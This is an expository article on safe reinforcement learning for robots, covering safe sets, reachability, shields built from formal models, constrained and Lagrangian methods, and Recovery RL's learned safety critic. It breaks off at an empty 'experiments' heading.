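# Safe reinforcement learning for robots with learned recovery policies and shields

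## What it takes to keep a learning robot safe

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how robots and other machines can learn a task by trial and error without causing serious harm, both while they learn and afterwards in use. A robot that explores has to try actions whose results are unknown, and on real hardware some of those actions damage the robot or hurt a bystander. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets*, Thananjeyan (2022) gave this as the reason most of the field's impressive results had stayed in simulation. One family of remedies lets the robot pursue its task but adds a second mechanism that checks each action before it reaches the motors and replaces the dangerous ones.

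Reinforcement learning describes the robot's situation at each moment by a *state*, such as its position and speed. The robot takes an *action*, such as a motor command, the world moves to a new state, and the robot receives a *reward*, a number that the designer has chosen to reflect progress on the task. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, nowadays usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

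r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. At γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Many algorithms also train a *critic*, a second network that estimates how much discounted reward will follow a given action in a given state. Researchers can train the same kind of network on a signal that marks crashes, and its output then measures danger. Such a network is a *safety critic*.

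### Failure set and safe set

The *failure set* contains the states that the robot must never enter, such as a collision or a fall. Checking at each step that the robot has not yet failed is not enough to keep it out of this set. For example, a cart rolling towards a wall at speed v, with brakes that can decelerate it at a maximum rate of a, needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 2 m/s, with 2 m/s² of braking, it needs 1 metre. If the cart is 0.9 metres from the wall, it has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. Even with full braking, it reaches the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

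The *safe set* contains the states from which some policy can avoid the failure set forever. For the cart, these are the combinations of distance d and speed v in which d exceeds v²/(2a). When a machine has momentum and limited brakes, the safe set is always smaller than the set of states that have not failed yet. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the example of a drone that flies at an obstacle too fast to turn away. They also use "safe set" more loosely, for any region outside the failure set in which some policy can hold the system indefinitely. The set of all parked positions among fixed obstacles meets this looser definition, so it is much easier to build a safe robot than a useful one. Researchers are therefore interested in the largest such region, which control theorists call the maximal safe set or the viability kernel.

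Reachability analysis computes this region. It starts from a *safety margin* g, a number that measures how close a state is to failure, for example minus the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state is the worst margin on the way ahead, under the best possible control:

V(s) = min over policies of (max over time of g).

With this sign convention, a higher V means more danger, and the safe set is where V is below zero. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines the same function with the sign reversed. For the cart, V is v²/(2a) − d. At 0.9 metres, V is +0.1 and the cart would overshoot by 0.1 metres. At 1.5 metres, V is −0.5 and the cart can stop with half a metre to spare. Where wind or other vehicles matter, the calculation also assumes the worst disturbance within a stated bound.

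### Task policy, backup policy and switching rule

Knowing the safe set suggests a design with three parts. A *task policy* pursues the reward, a *backup policy* serves only to avoid failure, and a switching rule checks each action the task policy proposes and decides which policy controls the robot. Reinforcement learning researchers call the mechanism that checks and replaces actions a *shield*, and control engineers call it a *safety filter*.

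The rule has to be applied to the state the cart would reach one step ahead. Suppose the cart's computer makes a decision ten times a second, and the cart is 1.1 metres from the wall at 2 m/s, which is inside the safe set by 10 centimetres. The task policy proposes to hold speed. By the next decision the cart would be 0.9 metres from the wall, outside the safe set and unable to stop in time. The shield must therefore reject the action now and let the backup policy brake, which stops the cart 10 centimetres short of the wall.

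The argument for such a design is a simple induction. If the robot starts in the safe set, every accepted action leads to another state in the set, and the backup policy can stay in the set from anywhere inside it, then the robot never fails. This holds regardless of the quality of the task policy, which can be a half-trained network or even a person. For example, in May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with this rescue because the system overrides a human pilot much as a shield overrides an unverified neural network.

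An ideal shield intervenes only when the proposed action would immediately take the robot out of the maximal safe set. Real shields use an approximation of this set, and if the approximation is too small, the robot brakes unnecessarily. Wang and colleagues note that if the task policy keeps pushing the robot towards the boundary, control can switch rapidly between the task and recovery policies. Some shields therefore substitute the nearest safe action instead of taking over completely.

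### Penalties and cost limits

Subtracting points for a crash would be a simpler remedy, but a policy that maximises expected reward will still risk a crash whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose a short cut past a shelf saves time worth 5 points and ends in a crash once in 1,000 passes. With a penalty of 1,000 points, crashes subtract an average of one point per pass, so the best policy takes the short cut.

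Raising the penalty for failure helps, and is sometimes enough to keep the best policy safe. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) covers deterministic systems in which every state outside the safe set leads to failure within a fixed number of steps T. It proves that above some finite penalty, the best policy never leaves the safe set and earns as much as any safe policy can. The penalty may have to be very large, because discounting reduces the weight of a crash T steps ahead. The bound grows with 1/γᵀ, which is about 190 for γ = 0.9 and T = 50. More important for a physical robot, the theorem describes the best policy, which a robot in training does not have yet. Still, Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated tasks in which penalties outperformed algorithms built specifically for constraints.

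The standard alternative keeps crashes out of the reward and counts them separately. A *constrained Markov decision process* has a reward and also a cost, say 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and the designer sets a budget d. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a compact statement: maximise the expected discounted reward J_r(π) of the policy π while its expected discounted cost J_c(π) stays at or below d. Most algorithms fold the limit into the objective by means of a multiplier λ,

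min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [ J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) ],

and go by the name of *Lagrangian methods*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violation, which rises while the robot is over budget and can fall once the policy has become cautious.

Because the limit applies to an expected value, it still allows some failures. Without discounting, and if a crash ends the episode, a budget of 0.01 allows an average of one crash per hundred episodes. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that the limit applies to an average over starting states and trajectories. A policy could therefore meet it and still crash every time it starts in one rarely used corner of the room.

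A risk budget of zero would rule this out in theory, but any positive budget creates another problem, which Massiani and colleagues show with a toy example. One action keeps the system where it is and earns nothing. The other earns one point and leads to failure, and the budget permits it 10% of the time. Taking it that often is optimal only if the penalty for failure is 10 points, and at that penalty the two actions have the same value. A policy that always fails then scores as well as one that never does.

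In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel observed that policies often break the safety limit during training, even when the final policy respects it. The multiplier responds to accumulated violations, so it reacts late and overshoots, and the policy alternates between breaking the limit and being too cautious. They damped these oscillations with correction terms borrowed from industrial controllers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the instability as a broadly recognised challenge.

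Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the limit on expected cost with a limit on the probability of any failure during an episode, which is closer to what a robot's owner cares about. They prove that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability any violation of this limit stays small throughout training. How small depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of trial runs used for each update. They transferred the resulting policies from simulation to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small drone, but they acknowledge that the software used for those tests does not meet all the assumptions of the proof. The limit also permits some failures, even when a robot stays within it.

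### Three strengths of claim

"Safe" therefore covers claims of very different strength. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish methods that guarantee a constraint, methods that satisfy it with a stated probability, and methods that only encourage it, such as penalties and expected-cost limits. This scale classifies methods by what they try to enforce, so judging a finished system also requires checking what its makers have shown it to enforce.

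The strongest claim is that the robot never fails as long as stated assumptions hold. For the cart, these include brakes that deliver 2 m/s², a correct distance reading and a wall that doesn't move. If a wet floor cuts the braking to 1.5 m/s², the cart needs 1.33 metres to stop, so a shield that waits until the 1-metre mark will always brake too late. Hsu and colleagues treat such guarantees as conditional, in answer to the complaint that they promise absolute safety. The guarantee defines an operational design domain, the circumstances in which the machine should work, and doesn't apply outside it.

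A weaker claim is that the robot fails with at most a stated probability. The period this probability covers matters as much as the number. A robot with a 99.9% chance of staying safe at each step has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 independent steps without a failure. Some papers state the limit per step and others per episode or for all future time, so their figures are not comparable. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but worry about them for cars, where the worst events are so rare that a statistical assessment can miss them.

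Many papers on learned shields can show only that the robot failed less often in tests. That result can be very useful, but it applies only to the conditions tested, and its precision depends on the number of runs. Fifty runs without a crash are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true crash rate of nearly 6%.

How strong a safety guarantee a robot needs depends on how much harm a failure would do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends strict constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic. For exploration in simulation, it recommends soft constraints, with a strict filter added when the robot goes into service.

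### From supervisory controllers to learned recovery

The backup arrangement comes from control engineering. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which switches between a simple controller that engineers can verify and a complicated one that performs better. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combination keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complicated one. If engineers had a model of the machine, they could use reachability analysis to find a principled place to switch, the edge of the safe set. In 2008 Schäfer and Udluft, with colleagues at Siemens and elsewhere, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They proposed a safety function that grades states and a backup policy that leads the system out of critical ones, and tested both on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine.

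Deep learning made it possible to learn the backup policy as well. During training, someone has to put the robot back after each attempt, and a bad attempt may leave it at the bottom of a cliff. To address this, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained a second policy to return the robot to its starting state, along with a critic for that policy. If the reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, the critic estimates the probability of returning, and one minus that estimate measures danger. When the danger of a proposed action exceeds a threshold, the robot does not execute it and the reset policy takes over.

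On a simulated pushing task, this method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. For a simulated running robot near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets and ended with a higher reward, since the robot spent less time stuck at the bottom. The method is weakest early in training, when the reset policy and its critic are both untrained. The critic can then miss a dangerous state, so the robot makes some irreversible mistakes before the protection works.

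In *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations*, Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018) avoided that early phase by learning from a supervisor who never fails. Their robot imitates demonstrations rather than learning from rewards, but the recovery problem is the same. They fitted a boundary around the states the supervisor had visited and treated the inside as safe. The backup policy takes over when the proposed command is large enough that it might carry the robot across the boundary. Because the policy has no model for predicting which direction leads back inside, it makes a tiny random movement, checks whether the robot has moved deeper into the region, reverses direction if not, and takes a small step. The steps shrink as the robot nears the boundary, and in the worst case the robot halts.

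Lee and colleagues proved that the robot cannot leave the region if each step moves it no farther than a fixed multiple of the size of the command and the region contains no failure states. They tested the method on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to follow a line drawn on gauze while a motorised platform shook it. Collisions, defined as straying more than 4 millimetres from the line, fell from 76% of runs to 12%. Completed runs rose from 24% to 52%, and in the remaining 36% the robot halted. The proof does not guarantee this drop in collisions, because the platform moves the gauze even when the robot is still, which breaks the first condition. In a simulated pushing task, the method cut collisions by 83%, but the robot completed only 65% as many runs as it did without protection.

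A boundary around good demonstrations classifies everything unfamiliar as dangerous. Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and others developed in the same Berkeley laboratory, instead trains its safety critic on examples of failure. Sim-to-Lab-to-Real trains a safety critic on a discounted version of the reachability value V.

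## Shields computed from a known model

When engineers can describe how the world may respond to a robot's actions, a computer can work out the safe set before the robot moves. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built shields for reinforcement learning this way in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The designer writes down a rule the robot must never break and a simplified model of its surroundings, and an algorithm computes a shield from them.

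### The safety game

The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learning controller opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to keep the energy bill low. It has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, because the designer does not know. Water leaves the tank at up to 1 litre per second, and while the valve is open it enters at between 1 and 2 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new setting for at least three seconds.

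Temporal logic is a notation for rules of this kind. It extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as G for "at every step from now on" and X for "at the next step". The formula G(level > 0) means that the tank never runs dry, and half of the valve rule is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

In words, whenever the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. The method accepts only rules for which any violation can be detected after a finite number of steps. "The tank never overflows" qualifies, but "the tank is eventually full" does not, because the tank could always fill later.

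The model of the surroundings is a finite abstraction, a list of coarse states and the possible transitions between them. For the tank, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 with it closed. The abstraction must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real tank can do, though it may also include things the real tank never does. It can leave out energy use because the rule doesn't involve it.

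The algorithm combines the rule and the abstraction into a game between two players, the environment and the controller. At each step, the environment picks any sensor reading the abstraction allows, and the controller responds with an action. The environment wins if the rule is ever broken. For the tank, the game has 602 states, which combine the water level with the recent history of the valve.

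To solve the game, the algorithm starts with all the states in which the rule has not been broken. It deletes any state where, after some possible reading, every action leads outside the remaining set. Each deletion can cause other states to meet this condition, so the algorithm repeats the pass until nothing changes. The remaining states form the *winning region* W, which is the safe set of the finite model.

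Suppose the tank contains 94 litres and the controller tries to open the valve. The valve must then stay open for three seconds, and with full inflow and no outflow the level would reach 96, 98 and then 100 litres, so the tank would overflow. From 93 litres the level would reach only 99, and the controller could close the valve in time. The shield therefore blocks the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres. It also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank may lose 3 litres.

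Written out, the actions that the shield allows in game state g after reading l are

allowed(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) is in W },

where δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows. Alshiekh and colleagues use this list in two ways. A *preemptive* shield gives the list to the learner, which must choose from it. A *post-posed* shield lets the learner propose anything and substitutes an allowed action when the proposal is not on the list. The post-posed kind also works with a finished policy whose training never involved a shield. If the learner submits a ranking of several actions, the shield executes the first safe one.

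### The guarantee and its proof

A four-step proof shows that the robot never breaks the rule, whatever action the task policy proposes, as long as the real world behaves as the abstraction permits.

1. The robot starts in W. If the starting state is not in W, no shield can guarantee the rule.
2. In every state of W, and after every possible reading, at least one action leads back into W. Otherwise the algorithm would have deleted the state. The list of allowed actions is therefore never empty.
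3. The robot executes only actions from this list, so its next state is also in W, and so is every state after that.
4. The algorithm kept only states in which the rule is intact, so the robot never breaks it.

The same induction supports every backup arrangement, but here a computer has checked each premise in the model. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the environment player could then force a violation using moves the abstraction allows. If each of those moves has some chance of happening, the robot would risk breaking the rule after that action no matter what it did next. Some of those moves may never happen in the real world, so a crude abstraction produces a shield that blocks harmless actions.

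The shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. If it doesn't, for instance if the inflow reaches 3 litres per second, the game counts as won and nothing further is required of the shield.

All the experiments were simulations. In two grid worlds, computing the shield took 2 seconds or less, and the shielded learners tended to learn faster than the unshielded ones. A car learned to drive around a block using a neural network. It never hit a wall with a shield, but without one it was still hitting walls at the end of training. In the water tank, both learners found the best policy, but the shielded one did so sooner. In *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game, the shield enforced rules about when to surface and left the score about the same.

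### When every action carries some risk

On a slippery floor or among unpredictable people, every action may carry some risk. The kind of shield described above blocks any action that could lead to failure, however unlikely, so it may leave the robot with no allowed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a shield that blocks only actions whose risk is too high. A program called a model checker computes this risk for each state and action, as the probability of reaching the failure set if the robot takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible.

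For example, suppose a robot is beside a ledge. Moving forward makes it fall with probability 0.1, and stepping away makes it fall with probability 0.01. A shield with a limit of 0.05 per action blocks the first action and allows the second. But a robot that takes 100 actions at a risk of 0.01 each falls with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. To keep the total risk over 100 actions at 0.05, the limit would have to be about 0.0005 per action, and the shield would then block both actions.

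Jansen and colleagues avoid such dead ends by using a relative limit. With a strictness setting δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk available in that state. At δ = 0.5, the robot on the ledge may take actions up to twice as risky as "step away", so "forward" stays blocked and "step away" is always available. The rule does not limit the total risk over a series of actions, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can still lead to failure with high probability. Their calculation covers only ten steps because the probability of failure over an unlimited period is often 1 and errors in the model accumulate.

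One test of the method used the arcade game Pac-Man, with the ghosts' habits estimated from their movements in small mazes. Over 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of wins from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, it raised the share only from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts in the largest maze, there were no wins with or without the shield, although the shield improved the score. Ghosts can take more than ten steps to surround the player, and by the time the danger is within the shield's range, there may be no way out. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

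*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, no shield can enforce a limit on the total probability of failure without blocking some policy that already respects it. Suppose the limit is 0.5, and a coin toss sends the robot into a left or a right corridor, each with a shortcut that always ends in a crash. A policy that takes only one of the shortcuts fails half the time, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes both always fails. When the robot is in the left corridor and proposes the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right one. Allowing the shortcut in both corridors lets the total probability of failure reach 1, while blocking it in either interferes with a policy that respects the limit.

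The designer must then choose which guarantee to weaken. A shield can treat unobserved branches as if the robot took the greatest possible risks there. This keeps the total risk within the limit, but in tests by Heck and colleagues, such a shield allowed only what a classical shield would. Treating those branches as if the robot behaved perfectly allows every acceptable policy, but also some unacceptable ones.

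Their more practical proposal starts with only the safest actions and grows more permissive between episodes. After each episode, it computes the worst total risk of allowing the choices the task policy proposed, and admits those that keep the total within the limit. In the corridor example, it might admit the left short cut and would then have to refuse the right one permanently. It stays safe throughout, but it may need a very large record of past choices before it becomes permissive. It also has to wait until an episode ends to update, because updating during one can let an unsafe policy through, as Heck and colleagues show.

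### Continuous motion and rules that conflict

A real robot moves through continuous space and can choose any speed within its range. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of temporal logic that handles real numbers, so its shield can prevent collisions without a grid of positions. The simulated robot must reach a target among obstacles without a map, using 23 distance readings from a laser scanner. Each command turns the robot by some angle and then moves it some distance. The collision rules forbid a right turn if any reading is below a threshold calculated for that direction, and limit each forward move to less than the distance to anything in the robot's path. When the shield rejects a command, an optimiser looks for a safe one close to it.

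A set of rules is *realizable* if, for every possible sensor reading and every possible content of the shield's memory, at least one action satisfies all the rules. A *satisfiable* set only has to be possible to meet in some situation. With collision rules alone, Kim and colleagues' robot often swung back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out, so they added a rule against repeating roughly the same action in roughly the same place within a set number of steps. If the memory is long and the shield sorts actions into only a few coarse groups, this rule can eventually prohibit every action that the collision rules allow, which makes the combined set unrealizable.

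In one such configuration, the shield found no permitted action at some point in 336 of 500 test episodes. In another, this never happened in 500 episodes, but the mathematical check showed that the rules could still conflict. Kim and colleagues run this check before deployment and use only rule sets that pass. The check may reject a usable shield because it also counts situations the shielded robot could never reach.

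The best-trained policies reached the target in 87% to 88% of runs without a shield and collided in 3%. With all the rules and the optimiser, they reached it in 90% to 92% and had no collisions. In a harder test, one policy lost its laser readings while the shield kept them. The shield cut that policy's collisions from 78% of runs to 1% and raised its successes from 22% to 69%. The remaining collisions involved obstacles that the scanner's separate beams had missed, so the sensors did not meet the proof's assumptions. Policies that Kim and colleagues trained on the same task with a Lagrangian method still collided in 5% to 9% of runs.

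This robot has no momentum, so checking the next move is enough to prevent a collision. A vehicle that takes some distance to stop needs a rule that checks more than the next move. The paper also lists the time needed to compute a replacement action as an open problem.

### Proofs that adapt to measurements

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, treat momentum with algebra instead of a table of states. Their example is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. It has position x and speed v, it can accelerate at A or brake at B, and its controller decides at least once every T seconds. The shield allows acceleration only if

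x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The first three terms give the train's position after one more period of acceleration, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 m/s, with A and B both 1 m/s² and T equal to 1 second, the train may accelerate only if at least 241 metres of track remain. A proof in a logic for physical systems covers all real values of position and speed at once.

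The weak point is B, the guaranteed braking rate, because nobody knows exactly how well the brakes will work. If a cautious designer assumes poor brakes, the train approaches every stop very slowly. Feng and colleagues keep B as a symbol in the proof and let the train improve its estimate in service. If the train can at first rely on only 0.5 m/s², it needs 400 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Once measurements support 0.8 m/s², it needs 250 metres. The same proof covers both values and requires only that a tighter estimate never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

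Measurements are noisy, so each new estimate has a small probability of being wrong. The shield deducts this probability from a total risk budget, typically around one in a million. This limits the risk that accumulates over many actions, which a limit on each action does not do. When the remaining budget is too small for another update, the shield keeps its old estimate. A learned policy can decide when to update the estimate and how to weight the measurements, but it may not base these decisions on the measured values. Otherwise it could keep only the most favourable readings, and the stated probability would no longer hold.

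The same approach can handle a track whose slope is unknown and varies from place to place. If the designer knows how quickly the slope can change, a measurement at one point bounds how steep the track can be nearby. An expert has to write the equations and the noise model and identify the condition that stays true throughout. Software can complete some of the resulting proofs automatically, but others need a person to guide them.

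### Speed, acceleration and jerk

Avoiding a wall is not the only reason to restrict motion. A vehicle can stop in time and still injure its passengers by braking too hard. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, extend the safety game to limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. They calculate these from successive positions on a grid. With one step as the unit of time, speed is the difference between the last two positions, and acceleration is

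s(t) − 2s(t−1) + s(t−2).

A limit on acceleration involves three positions, and a limit on jerk involves four. One of these is the next position, so the shield has to remember two positions for acceleration and three for jerk, including the current one. Cano and colleagues prove that a shorter memory is not enough in some games.

Computing time rises steeply with the number of past positions a limit requires. For k remembered positions, the worst-case time grows with the number of grid positions to the power k + 1, multiplied by the number of actions. With 1,000 positions, that means a million combinations for speed and a trillion for jerk. Cano and colleagues reduce the work by solving the simplest limits first. If a car is already too fast to avoid the wall, there is no need to examine its acceleration. On a grid of 470 by 120 cells, this cut the computing time from 48 seconds to 19. On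 a slightly larger grid with looser limits and a higher top speed, the early stages ruled out almost nothing, and every method tested took longer than the 60 seconds allowed.

### Why the model outgrows the robot

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that few reinforcement learning researchers use shields mainly because even a small model takes skill to write and convenient software is lacking. Their Python library, TempestPy, computes a shield and connects it to standard training programs. A companion set of grid worlds, MiniGridSafe, generates the formal model automatically. In one world, where the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents, while the unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training. The user sets a limit on the risk of each action, which is calculated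 as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. Unless the limit is zero, the risks can therefore still add up as they do on the ledge. The tool also stores every state separately, which restricts it to small worlds, and automatic models for robot simulators are still future work.

Storing every state separately soon becomes impossible. A full model of the Pac-Man maze had about 10⁵⁰ states, mostly because each dot may or may not have been eaten. The dots affect the score but not the danger, and removing them left about 10¹² states. Jansen and colleagues then calculated the risk from each ghost separately and ignored ghosts more than ten steps away. The largest maze still took about six hours to compute.

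A four-legged robot with twelve motors has twelve joint angles and twelve joint speeds. Dividing each of these into ten intervals gives 10²⁴ combinations, a trillion times as many as in the maze, even without counting the tilt and speed of the body. The designer can leave out few of these quantities, because almost all of them affect whether the robot falls. The designer also cannot treat the joints one at a time, as with the ghosts, because lifting one leg shifts weight onto the others.

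Coarser intervals don't solve the problem either. If a joint turns through 180 degrees, each of its ten intervals covers 18 degrees. A single cell may then contain both a stable stance and one in which the robot is about to fall. A conservative abstraction has to treat the whole cell as dangerous, so the shield would block ordinary steps. Halving every interval would multiply the number of states by 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Algebraic proofs avoid the grid, but they require equations for the robot and the ground it walks on.

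A camera makes this harder, because even a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades, can take about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ forms. Rather than list them all, the designer would need a reliable way to extract from the image the few facts the rule mentions, such as the distance to a person. The *Seaquest* experiment did not need this step because Alshiekh and colleagues took the shield's inputs, such as depth and remaining oxygen, directly from the game's internal state, although the learner saw only the screen. A robot in a kitchen has no such internal state to read from. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, instead learn a model from images and use it to predict violations, but their guarantees are weaker.

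## Recovery RL: learning where collisions become likely

In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), the robot learns which actions tend to end in failure from recorded accidents instead of relying on a hand-written model. One example in the paper is a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, someone has to wipe up the milk and put the carton back before the robot can try again.

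The robot starts without knowing its own physics or which states are failures. It receives a signal c, which is 1 in a failure state and 0 otherwise, and a failure ends the attempt. The robot learns both its safety critic and its backup policy from this signal.

### Staged accidents and the risk equation

Training begins before the robot attempts its task, with a set of recorded steps that include failures. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed a simulated robot at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper has to lift a red block from among others, a simple controller guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to the last movements, which made blocks likely to topple. The records need not include any successes at the task, so logs from other jobs in the same surroundings could also be used, but they should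 cover many ways of failing. The recorded failures are real violations, though people can supervise them and decide where they happen.

Each record contains a state s, an action a, the signal c and the next state s′. The critic Q learns to satisfy

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the next action and E is the average over whatever may happen next. In a failure state the risk is 1. Anywhere else it is γ times the expected risk one step later. This γ is separate from the discount factor for rewards. The equation comes from Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, whose method, SQRL, uses the same critic without a backup policy.

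Training assigns risk scores to the actions that led to each accident, with lower scores for earlier actions. With γ at 0.65, the critic learns a score of 1 for the crashed state, 0.65 for the action that led into it, and 0.42 for the action before that. Because the critic is a neural network, it also produces scores for situations that never appear in the records, and these can be wrong. As a precaution, two copies of the critic learn in parallel and the robot uses the higher score.

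The score also depends on which policy picks the next action, a′. In Recovery RL, a′ comes from a combined policy that switches between the task policy and the backup policy. The critic therefore estimates the risk of taking an action now and then continuing under this combined policy. Driving close to a wall can score low if the backup policy reliably steers the robot away again. The reachability value V is defined for the best possible control from then on, whereas this score is based on the control the robot currently has, so it falls as the backup policy improves.

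### What the threshold measures

At γ = 1, the score would be the probability of ever failing. Below 1, it also depends on how soon the failure would come. In Navigation 2, one of the simulated tasks, γ was 0.65 and the threshold was 0.2. A certain crash four steps away scores 0.65⁴, or 0.179, which is below the threshold, while one three steps away scores 0.275, which is above it. A 30% chance of crashing on the next step, with no danger after that, scores 0.195 and is also below the threshold.

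If a crash is certain, the threshold and γ together determine how many steps of warning the backup policy gets. A threshold of 0.2 therefore does not mean that the robot accepts a 20% risk. The table lists Thananjeyan and colleagues' settings for the version of Recovery RL with the simpler, model-free backup policy. The last column is calculated from these settings and assumes that the critic makes no errors.

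| Task | Recorded steps | Of these, failures | γ | Threshold | Steps of warning before a certain crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Image Maze | 20,000 | 3,466 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |
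| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 |

Three steps of warning can be enough for the point robot in Navigation 2, because its commands move it directly and it doesn't need to brake. The cart would need more when it is moving at 2 m/s, 1.1 metres from the wall. One more step at that speed makes the crash unavoidable, though the impact is still about eight steps away. With γ at 0.65, the action that makes the crash unavoidable scores only about 0.03, far below the threshold of 0.2. By the time the score reaches the threshold, braking can only soften the impact.

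A larger γ would help the cart, since at 0.95 the same action scores 0.66. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the critic's scores on maps of the navigation tasks and found that as γ rose, the scores climbed more gradually towards the obstacles, so the warning came earlier. But when they raised γ too far, high scores spread over most of the map, and safe and unsafe places became hard to tell apart.

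### Switching, recovering and relabelling

The *recovery set* contains every pair of state and action whose score exceeds the threshold. If the task policy proposes an action that falls in this set, the backup policy acts instead. Because the critic scores actions as well as states, the shield can reject a dangerous action before the robot takes it. Thananjeyan and colleagues mention a simpler variant that scores only states, which could intervene only after the robot had reached a dangerous one. They call every pair outside the recovery set safe, but this safe set is a learned estimate that changes with the policies and the threshold. It can include states from which no policy could avoid failure, as with the cart.

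Recovery RL builds the backup policy in two ways. The *model-free* version is a network that turns a state directly into an action. It is trained to lower the critic's score and adds no random exploration of its own.

The *model-based* version learns to predict the robot's next state and uses those predictions to plan. In the tasks without images, five networks trained on the same data make the predictions. At each decision, the planner tries 400 sequences of actions in the learned model, adds up the critic's scores along each, and keeps the 40 with the lowest totals. It then draws new sequences similar to those and repeats the process, for five rounds in total. The plans cover 5 to 15 steps. For images, another network first compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, and the planner predicts how those numbers will change.

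Switching between policies complicates the training of the task policy. Suppose the task policy proposes to drive forward into a wall, and the backup policy moves the robot left instead. If the training record pairs the outcome with the action "left", the task policy doesn't learn what its own proposal led to and may keep proposing to drive into the wall. *Action relabelling* addresses this by recording the proposed action instead of the executed one, as if driving forward had moved the robot left. This makes the shield part of the task policy's environment, so the policy can learn that proposing to drive into walls doesn't help with the task.

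The robot pretrains the critic and the backup policy on the recorded accidents, then starts its task. It stores each step twice, once with the proposed action to train the task policy and once with the executed action to train the critic and the backup policy. All the networks then update on the stored data, except a model-based backup policy, which updates at the end of the episode.

Videos on the project page of Thananjeyan and colleagues show the system in a maze. Early in training, the task policy heads straight for the goal, and the robot bounces back and forth because the backup policy stops it at every wall. Later, the robot reaches the goal, but the backup policy still has to intervene occasionally. By the end, the robot takes an efficient route and the backup policy rarely acts.

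### The experiments

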